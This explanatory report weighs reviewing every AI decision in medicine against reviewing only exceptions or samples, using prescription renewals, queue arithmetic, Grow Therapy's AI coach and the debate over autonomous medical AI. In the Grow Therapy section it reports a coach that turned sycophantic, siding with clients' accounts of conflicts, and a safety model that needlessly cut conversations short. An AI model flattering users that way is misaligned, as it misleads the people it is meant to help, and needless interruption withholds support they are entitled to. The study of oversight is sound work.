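# Human review of AI decisions in medicine and other regulated fields: every case or only the exceptions

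## What it means for a person to review an AI decision

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines an AI system's output and can change or stop it. The output may be a reading of a scan, a ruling on an insurance claim or a proposed prescription. Clinicians, companies and officials disagree about how much review there should be. Review takes time from experts who are already scarce, and AI systems now produce more decisions than those experts can check carefully. Without review, though, some of the systems' errors reach patients. In 2026 the disagreement arose in Utah, which had let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions. The state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, partly out of concern for patients' safety, but the Department of Commerce declined, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, a local news report.

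People on both sides use "review" for quite different arrangements, as a single prescription can illustrate.

### One prescription, four arrangements

Repeat prescriptions are routine, and *The impact of COVID-19 on electronic repeat dispensing (eRD) in general practice* puts them at about 80% of all prescriptions issued in England. Suppose a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for six years asks for another 90 days of it, and an AI system proposes to renew the prescription. But two weeks ago a hospital blood test showed that the patient had high potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat. Lisinopril can raise potassium further, so someone ought to hold the renewal and ring the patient.

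Under **review before release**, no AI decision takes effect until a person approves it. The doctor sees the request, the AI's proposal and whatever part of the record the software displays, and can stop an error any time before signing. The patient waits until then. *Time optimization in primary care* (Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) timed eight Portuguese general practitioners over 100 ordinary renewals, without AI or patient contact, and found a mean of 1 minute 55 seconds per renewal.

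Two minutes may not be enough to find the potassium result. Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021), in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, shadowed five Finnish doctors as they renewed prescriptions and held group discussions with seven more. The doctors usually had to look up the patient's history, laboratory results, current prescriptions and pharmacy records, which were in separate databases. The medication list was rarely up to date, and patients could not add a remark to the request. When requests piled up, the doctors felt that renewing became more a technical task than a decision about treatment.

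Under **review after release**, the prescription goes to the pharmacy at once and the doctor checks it later, perhaps the same evening, with the same record as before. The doctor can still stop the error if the check comes before the patient collects the tablets. After that, the doctor can only limit the harm by telephone. Checking every case this way saves no expert time, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the check and the doctor can do the checks in a batch.

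In **sampling review**, a person checks a share of decisions, often chosen at random, to estimate the quality of all of them. This cuts review time in proportion to the sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives 10% as an example rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), and wants samples to include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. The reviewer sees a set of past decisions side by side. With a 10% sample, there is a 90% chance that nobody reviews the decision about the lisinopril patient, and any review will probably come too late.

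Under **review by exception**, a person sees only the cases that a rule, a model or a patient has flagged, and the system releases the rest. An exceptional case, or edge case, is one set apart because it is uncertain, unusual, high-stakes or disputed. For example, a rule might hold every lisinopril renewal for a patient with high potassium. If a hospital test found the high potassium and the result is in the system's data, the request goes to a pharmacist or doctor before release, along with the reason for the flag. If the result is missing, the rule can't flag the request, and the system releases the renewal without human review. Much therefore depends on which records the system can reach, which is the subject of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

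Flagged cases also take longer. In PINCER, an English trial, pharmacists followed up prescribing risks that a computer had identified in general practices. *Description and process evaluation of pharmacists' interventions* reports that they estimated a median of 20 minutes to review each case, recommend a change and see it through. A full medicines review, which includes a conversation with the patient, takes much longer. *Characterising pharmacist interventions from person-centred medicines reviews in general practice settings* reports that pharmacists spent a mean of 157 minutes on each review and made 12 interventions per patient. Saying that a professional reviewed a case can therefore mean they spent anything from two minutes to two and a half hours on it.

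Real schemes combine the arrangements or move between them. Utah's plan starts with approval before release, then moves to a check soon after issue, and ends with random sampling (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and lawmakers usually describe human review in terms of a loop. *Human oversight*, from datacraft, follows EU usage in defining three roles: a **human in the loop** intervenes in every decision, a **human on the loop** helps design the system and monitors it, and a **human in command** oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it.

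Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses "in the loop" to mean that the system takes no action without a person's approval. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) uses it to mean constant physical control, like a driver's control of a car. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, though that researcher is "in the loop" by the aerospace paper's definition.

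*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. It calls a required approval a "gate", because no decision comes out without it, and a chance to veto a "switch", because the decision goes ahead unless someone intervenes. If the doctor does nothing, the lisinopril patient gets no prescription under a gate and a dangerous one under a switch. The paper also distinguishes a person who can act before a decision takes effect from one who reads the logs afterwards and can only influence later decisions. People use "on the loop" for both, including a doctor with ten minutes to cancel this renewal and an auditor reviewing last month's.

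The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Its Polish example shows that a person can have a means of intervening but lack most of the other conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they also had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The later EDPS checklist turns such lessons into measures an organisation can verify, including a maximum workload per shift and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

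Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems because they think it conflates being informed with being in control. A doctor who receives a daily list of AI renewals is informed, but has no control without the power to cancel one. They suggest asking who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A company that announces a "human in the loop" has answered none of these questions. Still, the metaphor is probably too entrenched in policy to disappear, and the distinction between a gate and a switch preserves something useful in it.

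### Advice and action

An advisory tool offers a suggestion and leaves the decision to a clinician. **Autonomous AI** is a system whose output takes effect without a person approving that case. The line sounds sharp, yet official classifications draw it in different places. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, whose taxonomy the responsible panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The AMA has divided the autonomous class into three levels:

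- At level I the system offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a physician or other qualified professional must act to implement them.
- At level II it initiates them, with an alert or a chance to override, though a professional may still have to act.
- At level III it initiates treatment, and a professional who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

A level I system cannot do anything to a patient by itself. If a system is autonomous only when no person has to approve the case, a level I system is not autonomous, regardless of its billing category.

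A decision can be automated in effect even when a person formally makes it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation should treat the tool as if it were operating autonomously. The concern is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Researchers have observed this bias in experiments with radiologists and others.

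### Counting the errors

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 renewal requests, and a person should hold 200 of them. The **prevalence**, the share of cases in which the problem is present, is then 2%. Suppose also that the system correctly flags 90% of the 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged for a person | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to renew | 180 | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
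| Safe to renew | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

A **false positive** is a safe request that the system flags, and a **false negative** is an unsafe request that it lets through. The system handles both kinds of request well, but only 27% of its flags are right because safe requests are so much more common. If 10% of requests were unsafe, two-thirds of its flags would be right. Its makers could set it to flag more of the unsafe requests, but this usually produces more false positives too, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*.

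Of the 9,330 requests that the system would release, 20 are unsafe, or about one in 467. At the Portuguese pace, a doctor would need nearly 300 hours to review all 9,330. Suppose the doctor would spot 14 of the 20 errors when working from the record alone, but only 8 with the words "safe to renew" on the screen. The **catch rate**, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects, would then drop from 70% to 40%, and automation bias would account for the six additional misses.

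Reviewers also make **wrong overrides**, changing correct outputs into incorrect ones. If the doctor blocks one in 200 of the safe renewals, 47 patients go without a drug they should have had, while the review protects 8 others. The review may still be worthwhile if the 8 were in serious danger and the 47 miss only a day of the drug. Judging a review scheme therefore requires counting its wrong overrides as well as the errors it catches.

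The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much time the alternatives take. Checking all 10,000 requests takes about 320 hours, whether before or after release. Checking a random 10% of the released requests takes about 30 hours. That sample contains, on average, two of the 20 dangerous requests, with roughly a 12% chance of containing none. Reviewing the 670 flagged requests at PINCER's 20 minutes each takes about 223 hours and finds none of the 20, since the system never flagged them. These times come from different tasks in different countries, and the pharmacists' 20 minutes included follow-up work, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. If each flagged case gets proper attention, review by exception saves less expert time than the small number of flags would suggest.

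### What the review is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a person in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing decisions down and preserving jobs, and complain that policymakers rarely specify which they want. Four purposes matter most in medicine, and they require different kinds of review.

The most obvious purpose of review is to catch errors like the overlooked potassium result. The test is how many errors the reviewer removes, how many the reviewer adds, and how long the review takes.

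A reviewer may also consider facts missing from the data. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusion, even if the system processed its data correctly. Reviewers can correct for this only if they have information the system lacks, which often has to come from the patient. A doctor who reads the same record the AI used and never speaks to the patient, as in the renewals that Leite-Costa and colleagues timed, is unlikely to have that information.

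Another purpose of review is to give the patient a person who can explain a refusal, listen to an objection and take responsibility. Crootof and colleagues treat justification, dignity and accountability as separate roles, and they note that a person can make a decision more legitimate without making it more accurate. They also warn that organisations sometimes keep a person in place to take the blame. This person need not approve decisions in advance, since a doctor whom the patient can reach after a refusal, and who has the power to reverse it, may serve the purpose as well or better.

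Finally, people review decisions to learn how the system fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from correcting single outputs as they appear. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist overrides one wrong reading, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many readings and a governance committee may restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. A well-drawn sample of decisions suits this purpose. If doctors fix errors but no one records the corrections, the hospital may learn nothing from them, even when there are many.

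An argument against one of these purposes may not apply to another. Proof that doctors miss most of an AI's errors would badly weaken the case for review as a way to catch errors, but it would not settle whether the lisinopril patient is owed a doctor who is responsible for the prescription. Reviewing a large enough sample of decisions can reveal the system's faults, but it helps that patient only if the sample includes their request and someone reads it in time.

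## The case that reviewing every decision does not scale

The argument for reserving human review for exceptions usually starts with staffing. At a conference in April 2026, Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, said that keeping a person in the loop was not feasible, or even necessary, in every instance. He said physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary and citation it produces. He thought people mattered most where someone has to act. If AI detects that a hospital patient is deteriorating for lack of fluids, a clinician still has to give them. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told the same panel that health systems rely on the human in the loop for safety even though people are terrible at monitoring algorithms. "Plus, there are not enough humans," he added, according to Becker's Hospital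 Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*.

Hospitals also lack enough staff to follow up on what AI finds. Adusumalli, a cardiologist, pointed to programs that find signs of heart disease in CT scans and ECGs. A finding may call for an echocardiogram and then an appointment, and patients wait for both. At Jefferson Health, also in Philadelphia, staff built an AI system that rereads the past year's MRI scans for possible neurological disease, but the team is too small to follow up on everything it finds. When specialists spend time confirming AI output, they have less time for patients who need follow-up. Pfeffer wants hospitals to work out how many extra staff a tool will require before they start using it.

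### Grow Therapy's 352,649 conversations

The executives spoke from experience and gave no measurements. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed mental health clinicians, has published some. It offers clients an AI coach to talk to between therapy sessions, and they had 352,649 conversations with it over ten months. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company supervises the coach without having clinicians check everything it writes. The paper argues that complete review would make the coach much less useful, and that clinicians who read hundreds of mostly sound conversations would tend to miss the rare bad one.

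If a clinician needed 5 minutes to read each conversation, the whole set would take about 29,400 hours, or 16 years for one reviewer working 1,800 hours a year. The company would have needed about 20 full-time reviewers to keep up over the ten months, which is expensive but possible. If the 25,000 clinicians had shared the reading equally, each would have spent about 70 minutes on it. The total alone is therefore not enough to conclude that complete review is impractical.

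The company could serve ten times as many conversations by buying more computing power, but reviewing them would take 160 reviewer-years. The 5 minutes also cover only reading a conversation after it has ended. If replies had to be reviewed before release, a clinician would have to approve each one while the client waited, sometimes in the middle of the night.

Grow Therapy's alternative has three layers, beginning with preventive design. Licensed psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which limit it to helping clients reflect and practice skills between sessions. The instructions bar it from diagnosing, recommending medication, changing a treatment plan or handling a crisis. The company tests new versions in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. A language model scores the coach's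 replies, and staff compare some of its scores with human ratings. The company's testers and an outside security firm also try to get the coach to break its rules.

The next safeguard is a separate language model that checks each message from the client in real time for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the system checks on the client and offers resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

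The last layer is continuous evaluation, which combines review by exception with random sampling. A language model scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers read a subset. Safety events take priority, and the company samples low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates. Clinicians also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which gives them a baseline for judging the automated scores.

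The clinicians found two faults this way. The safety model was unnecessarily interrupting conversations to send people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach had also become sycophantic when clients described conflicts with other people, agreeing with their account instead of helping them examine their own part. The company found that the coach's memory of earlier conversation contributed to this by leading it to adopt the client's view over many turns, so the company shortened that memory. Scult and colleagues report that later evaluations found improvement on both faults. A clinician approving one reply at a time might well have missed the sycophancy, since a single supportive reply can look harmless.

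This is useful evidence that sampling can reveal how a system fails, but it comes from interested parties. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The paper describes one deployment without a controlled comparison, so it can't show whether clients would have been safer if clinicians had read everything. The coach also has a narrower job than a system that prescribes drugs.

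In the paper, reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, so the flags direct attention well. But if the system flagged one conversation in ten, about 70% of the poor conversations would still be among the unflagged. The case for review by exception depends heavily on how well a system can pick out the cases that need a person.

### How a queue forms

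Total hours understate the difficulty, because cases do not arrive at an even pace. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, review times that also vary at random, and a rule that the reviewer takes cases in order. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then:

average time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour of uninterrupted work. For a reviewer who can clear 20 an hour, or one every 3 minutes, the formula gives these results:

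| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 99 |

Going from 18 arrivals an hour to 19.8 adds 10% to the work but makes the average time from arrival to decision ten times as long, because a reviewer can't use quiet periods to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. When several cases come at once, a reviewer with plenty of spare time soon clears them, but one who is busy 99% of the time is still working through them when the next cluster arrives. At 20 arrivals an hour or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as cases arrive at that rate.

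Real clinics are less rigid than this model. They take urgent cases first, and staff stay late or skip the difficult parts of the job. But the model still explains why a service that appears to have enough reviewers can have long delays. A hospital that wants every case reviewed quickly has to pay for reviewers who are idle part of the time, and few hospitals plan their staffing that way.

Review by exception shortens the queue. If only one in ten of the 19.8 hourly cases goes to the reviewer and each still takes 3 minutes, the average time in the system falls from 5 hours to just over 3 minutes. At PINCER's 20 minutes per flagged case, the reviewer could clear only three an hour, and the average flagged case would spend about 59 minutes in the system, including the review. Most of the benefit comes from the other nine-tenths of cases, which would not wait for review at all.

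### What waiting costs

An hour's delay hardly matters for a routine prescription renewal, but a delay of weeks can do harm. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by an emergency physician, describes patients who run out of an essential medicine and can't get a refill, a diabetic who hasn't seen a specialist for months because appointments are scarce, and urinary infections that spread to the kidneys because they weren't treated promptly. The physician argues that cost and the shortage of doctors leave many Americans choosing between AI and no care. If a doctor must approve every decision, these patients may not get one at all.

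A 2023 randomised trial offers some support for the point about delay. People with type 2 diabetes often need repeated changes to their insulin before they reach the right dose. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care from physicians. The gain came in a task with frequent, small decisions, where waiting for a doctor each time adds up.

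Heart failure may offer a larger opportunity. The physician in the Los Angeles Times says that 1% of patients receive the recommended combination of drugs and that over half die within five years. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is funding teams to build an AI agent that would support these patients between visits and call in the care team when necessary. ARPA-H wants the agent to write and modify prescriptions, and it plans a separate "supervisory agent" to check that clinical AI agents give safe and effective recommendations. Software would then do much of the routine checking, and people would see the cases it referred to them.

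The argument from access is strong for a patient who has no doctor, but much weaker for one whose doctor would answer the same afternoon. It also does not show how often the unreviewed AI would be wrong. Quick treatment is better than none only if its benefits outweigh the harm from errors that a human reviewer would have stopped. For this reason, the emergency physician, who has joined a company that uses AI to widen access to medicine, wants serious, enforceable regulation.

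### More reviewers, or faster ones

One objection is that health systems could hire more reviewers or give them better tools. In the queue model, with 19.8 arrivals an hour, adding a second reviewer who worked at the same speed and shared the queue would cut the average time from 5 hours to about 4 minutes. A tool that let a single reviewer work twice as fast would cut it to about 3 minutes.

Researchers have started to design such tools. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. It drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both in a "clinician cockpit", a screen that the researchers designed with physicians' help, and decides what to authorise. The physician does not have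 to attend the interview and can review the drafts at a convenient time.

This could save a lot of time while keeping review before release. But each patient still needs a physician's authorisation, so demand for physicians rises with the number of patients. If a tool doubles the reviewer's speed to 40 cases an hour and arrivals also double, to 39.6, the average time climbs back to two and a half hours. Faster review can also be less thorough. A doctor who works from an AI's summary has less to read, but may never learn of a high potassium result missing from the summary.

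An organization can hire more reviewers if money is the main constraint. Grow Therapy could probably find 20 if a law or an insurer required it, but it would have to charge more or offer less. Hiring doesn't solve the problem where there are no clinicians to hire, or where each new reviewer leaves a clinic short of a doctor. A health system could instead limit the AI to as many cases as its reviewers can check. This protects the quality of the review, but the remaining patients have to wait or go without care.

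Reviewing every decision is often possible with enough resources, so for most services the scale argument is about how best to use scarce clinicians. The argument is strongest where there are many cases, errors are rare and mild, and patients have few alternatives. A hospital that uses AI for a few dozen high-risk decisions a day can't fairly rely on this argument.

### The stronger claim that AI alone does better

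*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint published in JAMA in August 2026, challenges the belief that a doctor's careful review would improve each decision if there were time for it. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, both at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. They argue that in cognitive medical work AI alone will probably give better care than either physicians alone or physicians working with AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

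The authors name five tasks in which they think AI already equals or surpasses doctors: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics summarises the main studies they cite:

- Physicians judged AMIE against human doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50% for the doctors.
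- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
- A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

None of these results shows that adding a doctor makes the AI's decisions worse. For that claim, the authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved on people alone in tasks where people were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone in tasks where AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The authors blame people's tendency to distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more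 accurate, and expect physicians' skills to decline as they rely on AI.

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explains why better AI could make doctors' corrections harmful. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he says, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doctor catches 70% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides one in 200 of its correct decisions. If the AI is right in 90% of 10,000 cases, the doctor removes 700 errors and adds 45. If it is right in 99.9%, the doctor removes only 7 of the 10 errors and adds about 50. To break even at that accuracy, the doctor could wrongly override no more than about one in 1,400 correct decisions.

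The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how accurate the AI is and on doctors behaving the same way as it improves. Doctors who learn that a system is nearly always right may overrule it less often, so they would introduce fewer errors but also catch fewer of the AI's. Emanuel's 99.9% figure is hypothetical. In the study of complex cases, o3 was right in 60%, so a good reviewer could correct many errors if they could tell which answers were wrong. Newer models presumably make fewer errors, and most of the studies behind the viewpoint did not test models built for step-by-step reasoning.

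Training might change the result too. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone has outperformed people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning. But it adds that many participants in those studies had never used advanced generative AI before.

The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine, Southwick reports. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, objected that many were simulations without blinding and that some did not support the thesis, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues from the history of quality improvement that better scores on a measurable process often fail to produce better health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, for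 example, an AI support tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The tool advised clinicians and did not replace them, so the trial does not test whether AI alone is better.

Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-chosen facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he doubted that patients could supply those facts. In an Oxford study, AI diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, whose reply Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), answer that the lay people in that study were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into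 a bad headache. They prefer a study of 461 real visits in which AI questioned the patients directly. The AI made better treatment recommendations than the physicians, who could see what it had recommended. This study is the most relevant evidence in the exchange because it involved real patients and doctors who had access to AI advice. Like the studies that Ranji criticises, though, it compares the quality of recommendations, not patients' outcomes.

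Wachter also thinks the viewpoint neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He compares them to doormen, whom automatic doors did not replace because they also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that physicians' mistakes, unlike keeping a doorman, kill people, and that physicians make wrong diagnoses in about 12 million cases a year. Whyte denies that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. Others, including Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), think the doctor's lasting role is to be accountable for the decision.

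The Khoslas stand to gain if the forecast is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad thinks the central claim is entirely possible and says that authors in medical journals commonly profit from what they recommend. That is a fair reason not to single these authors out, but it is no reason to trust their selection of studies. Curai follows the moderate position. TecnoAndroid reports that the company treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a later essay by Khosla and a co-author, discloses the investment and calls for experiments that put AI in control. Emanuel also wants more studies in real clinics, and he says the lack of rules on regulation, liability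 and payment is holding them back.

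## The case that clinical decisions need a human check

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thinks that even prescription renewals, which are among the most routine clinical decisions, need a licensed practitioner. The board, made up of eight doctors and three physician assistants, wrote to the state's AI office on 20 April to recommend suspending the Doctronic programme immediately. The board had learned of the programme only after it went live.

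In June the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) and its Utah chapter wrote to the board. The ACP, whose 163,000 members are internal medicine doctors and medical students, accepts that AI can help with routine administration. It opposes letting AI renew prescriptions by itself "unless and until" independently validated evidence shows that this is safe, effective and fair, with appropriate physician oversight.

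At the AMA's annual meeting the same month, delegates told the association to press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI tools, Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The laws would require these tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. In November the AMA added that AI can't be licensed as a physician.

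These bodies have several distinct reasons for wanting a doctor involved, and not all of them require a doctor to check every decision.

### A routine request can hide an exception

A patient who is doing well and one whose medicine has started to cause harm can send in identical refill requests. The board's main argument is that a clinician should tell them apart by checking whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether a new drug interacts with the old one. Otherwise, the board warns, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The ACP adds that a refill request can be a doctor's chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. This is a serious problem for review by exception, because an exceptional case may look routine in the request.

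The argument depends on doctors using this chance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its May 2026 memorandum that they often don't. Many renewals arrive in a queue, and a covering clinician approves them without looking closely at recent laboratory results or blood pressure. The office admits that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. It also notes that pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. In Utah they can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

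Reassessment may still be valuable even though it is often cursory in practice, and many patients may already be missing out on it. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, unlike another 90 days of treatment. The office concedes that an AI exchanging text messages with a patient can't fully replace a pharmacist who can talk to the patient face to face or an emergency doctor who can examine them.

An AI may, however, ask more questions than a hurried doctor. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's chatbot asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, and that patients whose requests it refuses can get a free video consultation with a doctor. If patients answer accurately, the chatbot gives every request at least a basic reassessment. The board's argument therefore supports reassessing every patient, but it supports requiring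 a doctor to do it only if doctors find more problems in practice than the chatbot does. Independent experts told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that the evidence on autonomous prescribing is limited and largely unpublished.

Scheduled visits are another option. For apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, the Utah office proposed a first refill of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that. The doctor would have regular chances to notice a problem without approving every refill.

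The dispute is partly about what to compare AI with. The board compares it with a clinician who reassesses the patient properly. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, prefers a "better than today" standard in its non-binding plans of November 2026. The board's comparison is right for a patient who has a careful doctor, but the 22% of Utah adults with no primary care provider may get no care at all, so for them it is fairer to compare AI with the care they actually get.

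### What the record leaves out

A clinician may know or notice things that the AI's data don't contain. The Utah office notes that a pharmacy dispensing record shows only which drugs a patient received and when, while a full medical record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription still looks active. The office concedes that such gaps matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

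If the missing information exists in another record, the remedy is better data. When no record contains it, as with dizziness that a patient mentions only when asked about falls, doctors need more contact with patients. A doctor who reads only the record the AI read lacks the same information, so reviewing every case helps only if the reviewer also gets the better data or talks to the patient.

Missing information can also make tests of these systems misleading. **Concordance** is the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician agree. The ACP warned that high concordance does not by itself show that an AI is safe to use independently. If the AI and the doctor both work from a record that lacks the high potassium result, both will renew the lisinopril, and the case will count as a success. The ACP wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems,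 which would mean consulting fuller records or following up with patients.

Utah tried to limit the danger by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and clinical experts vetted the list before launch. But members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about several of the remaining drugs. The office then proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring laboratory results for others, including apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. This suggests that the board was right to want to be consulted before launch. But its members' advice led to proposals that cover whole groups of drugs, and these could protect every patient who takes the drugs without a doctor reading each request.

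### One fault, thousands of patients

During the AMA's debate in June, Avani Patel, a doctor from Mississippi, retold another delegate's story about an AI program that had diagnosed diabetes after reading a patient's haemoglobin level of 11.2 as an HbA1c result. HbA1c measures average blood sugar, and 11.2% would be very high. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The story appears in a MedPage Today report reposted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026).

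This is a second-hand anecdote about one patient, but it illustrates how software errors can differ from human ones. A program that confuses the two numbers may do so on every report with the same layout, while a tired doctor who confuses them will probably read the next report correctly.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions and a single fault makes 0.5% of them wrong. The system would make 5,000 errors, as many as 1,000 doctors who each made 1,000 decisions and got 0.5% wrong. But the doctors' errors would have many causes and affect many kinds of patient. The software's errors would be of the same kind and might all affect patients of one laboratory, nearly all of whom would get a wrong decision. A second clinic that used the same software would probably repeat the error instead of correcting it.

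Repetition also makes the fault easier to find. At the Portuguese doctors' pace of 1 minute 55 seconds per case, reviewing the million decisions would take:

| Share reviewed | Decisions reviewed | Hours of review | Average number of errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 31,900 | 5,000 |
| Random 1% | 10,000 | 319 | 50 |
| Random 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 | 5 |

If reviewers recognised 40% of the errors they saw, those who read the 0.1% sample would spot two on average, with about a 14% chance of spotting none. Once engineers understood the fault, they could correct it for every future patient, which is much easier than correcting 1,000 doctors who make different mistakes.

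The drawback is delay, because on average about 1,000 patients would receive the wrong decision before one of their cases entered the 0.1% sample, or about 100 with a 1% sample. Reviewing every decision before release would stop 2,000 of the 5,000 errors at the same catch rate. It could also reveal the fault much sooner, but someone would have to collect the corrections. If 1,000 doctors shared the work, each would see about five of the errors and recognise two, perhaps months apart, and might take them for isolated mistakes.

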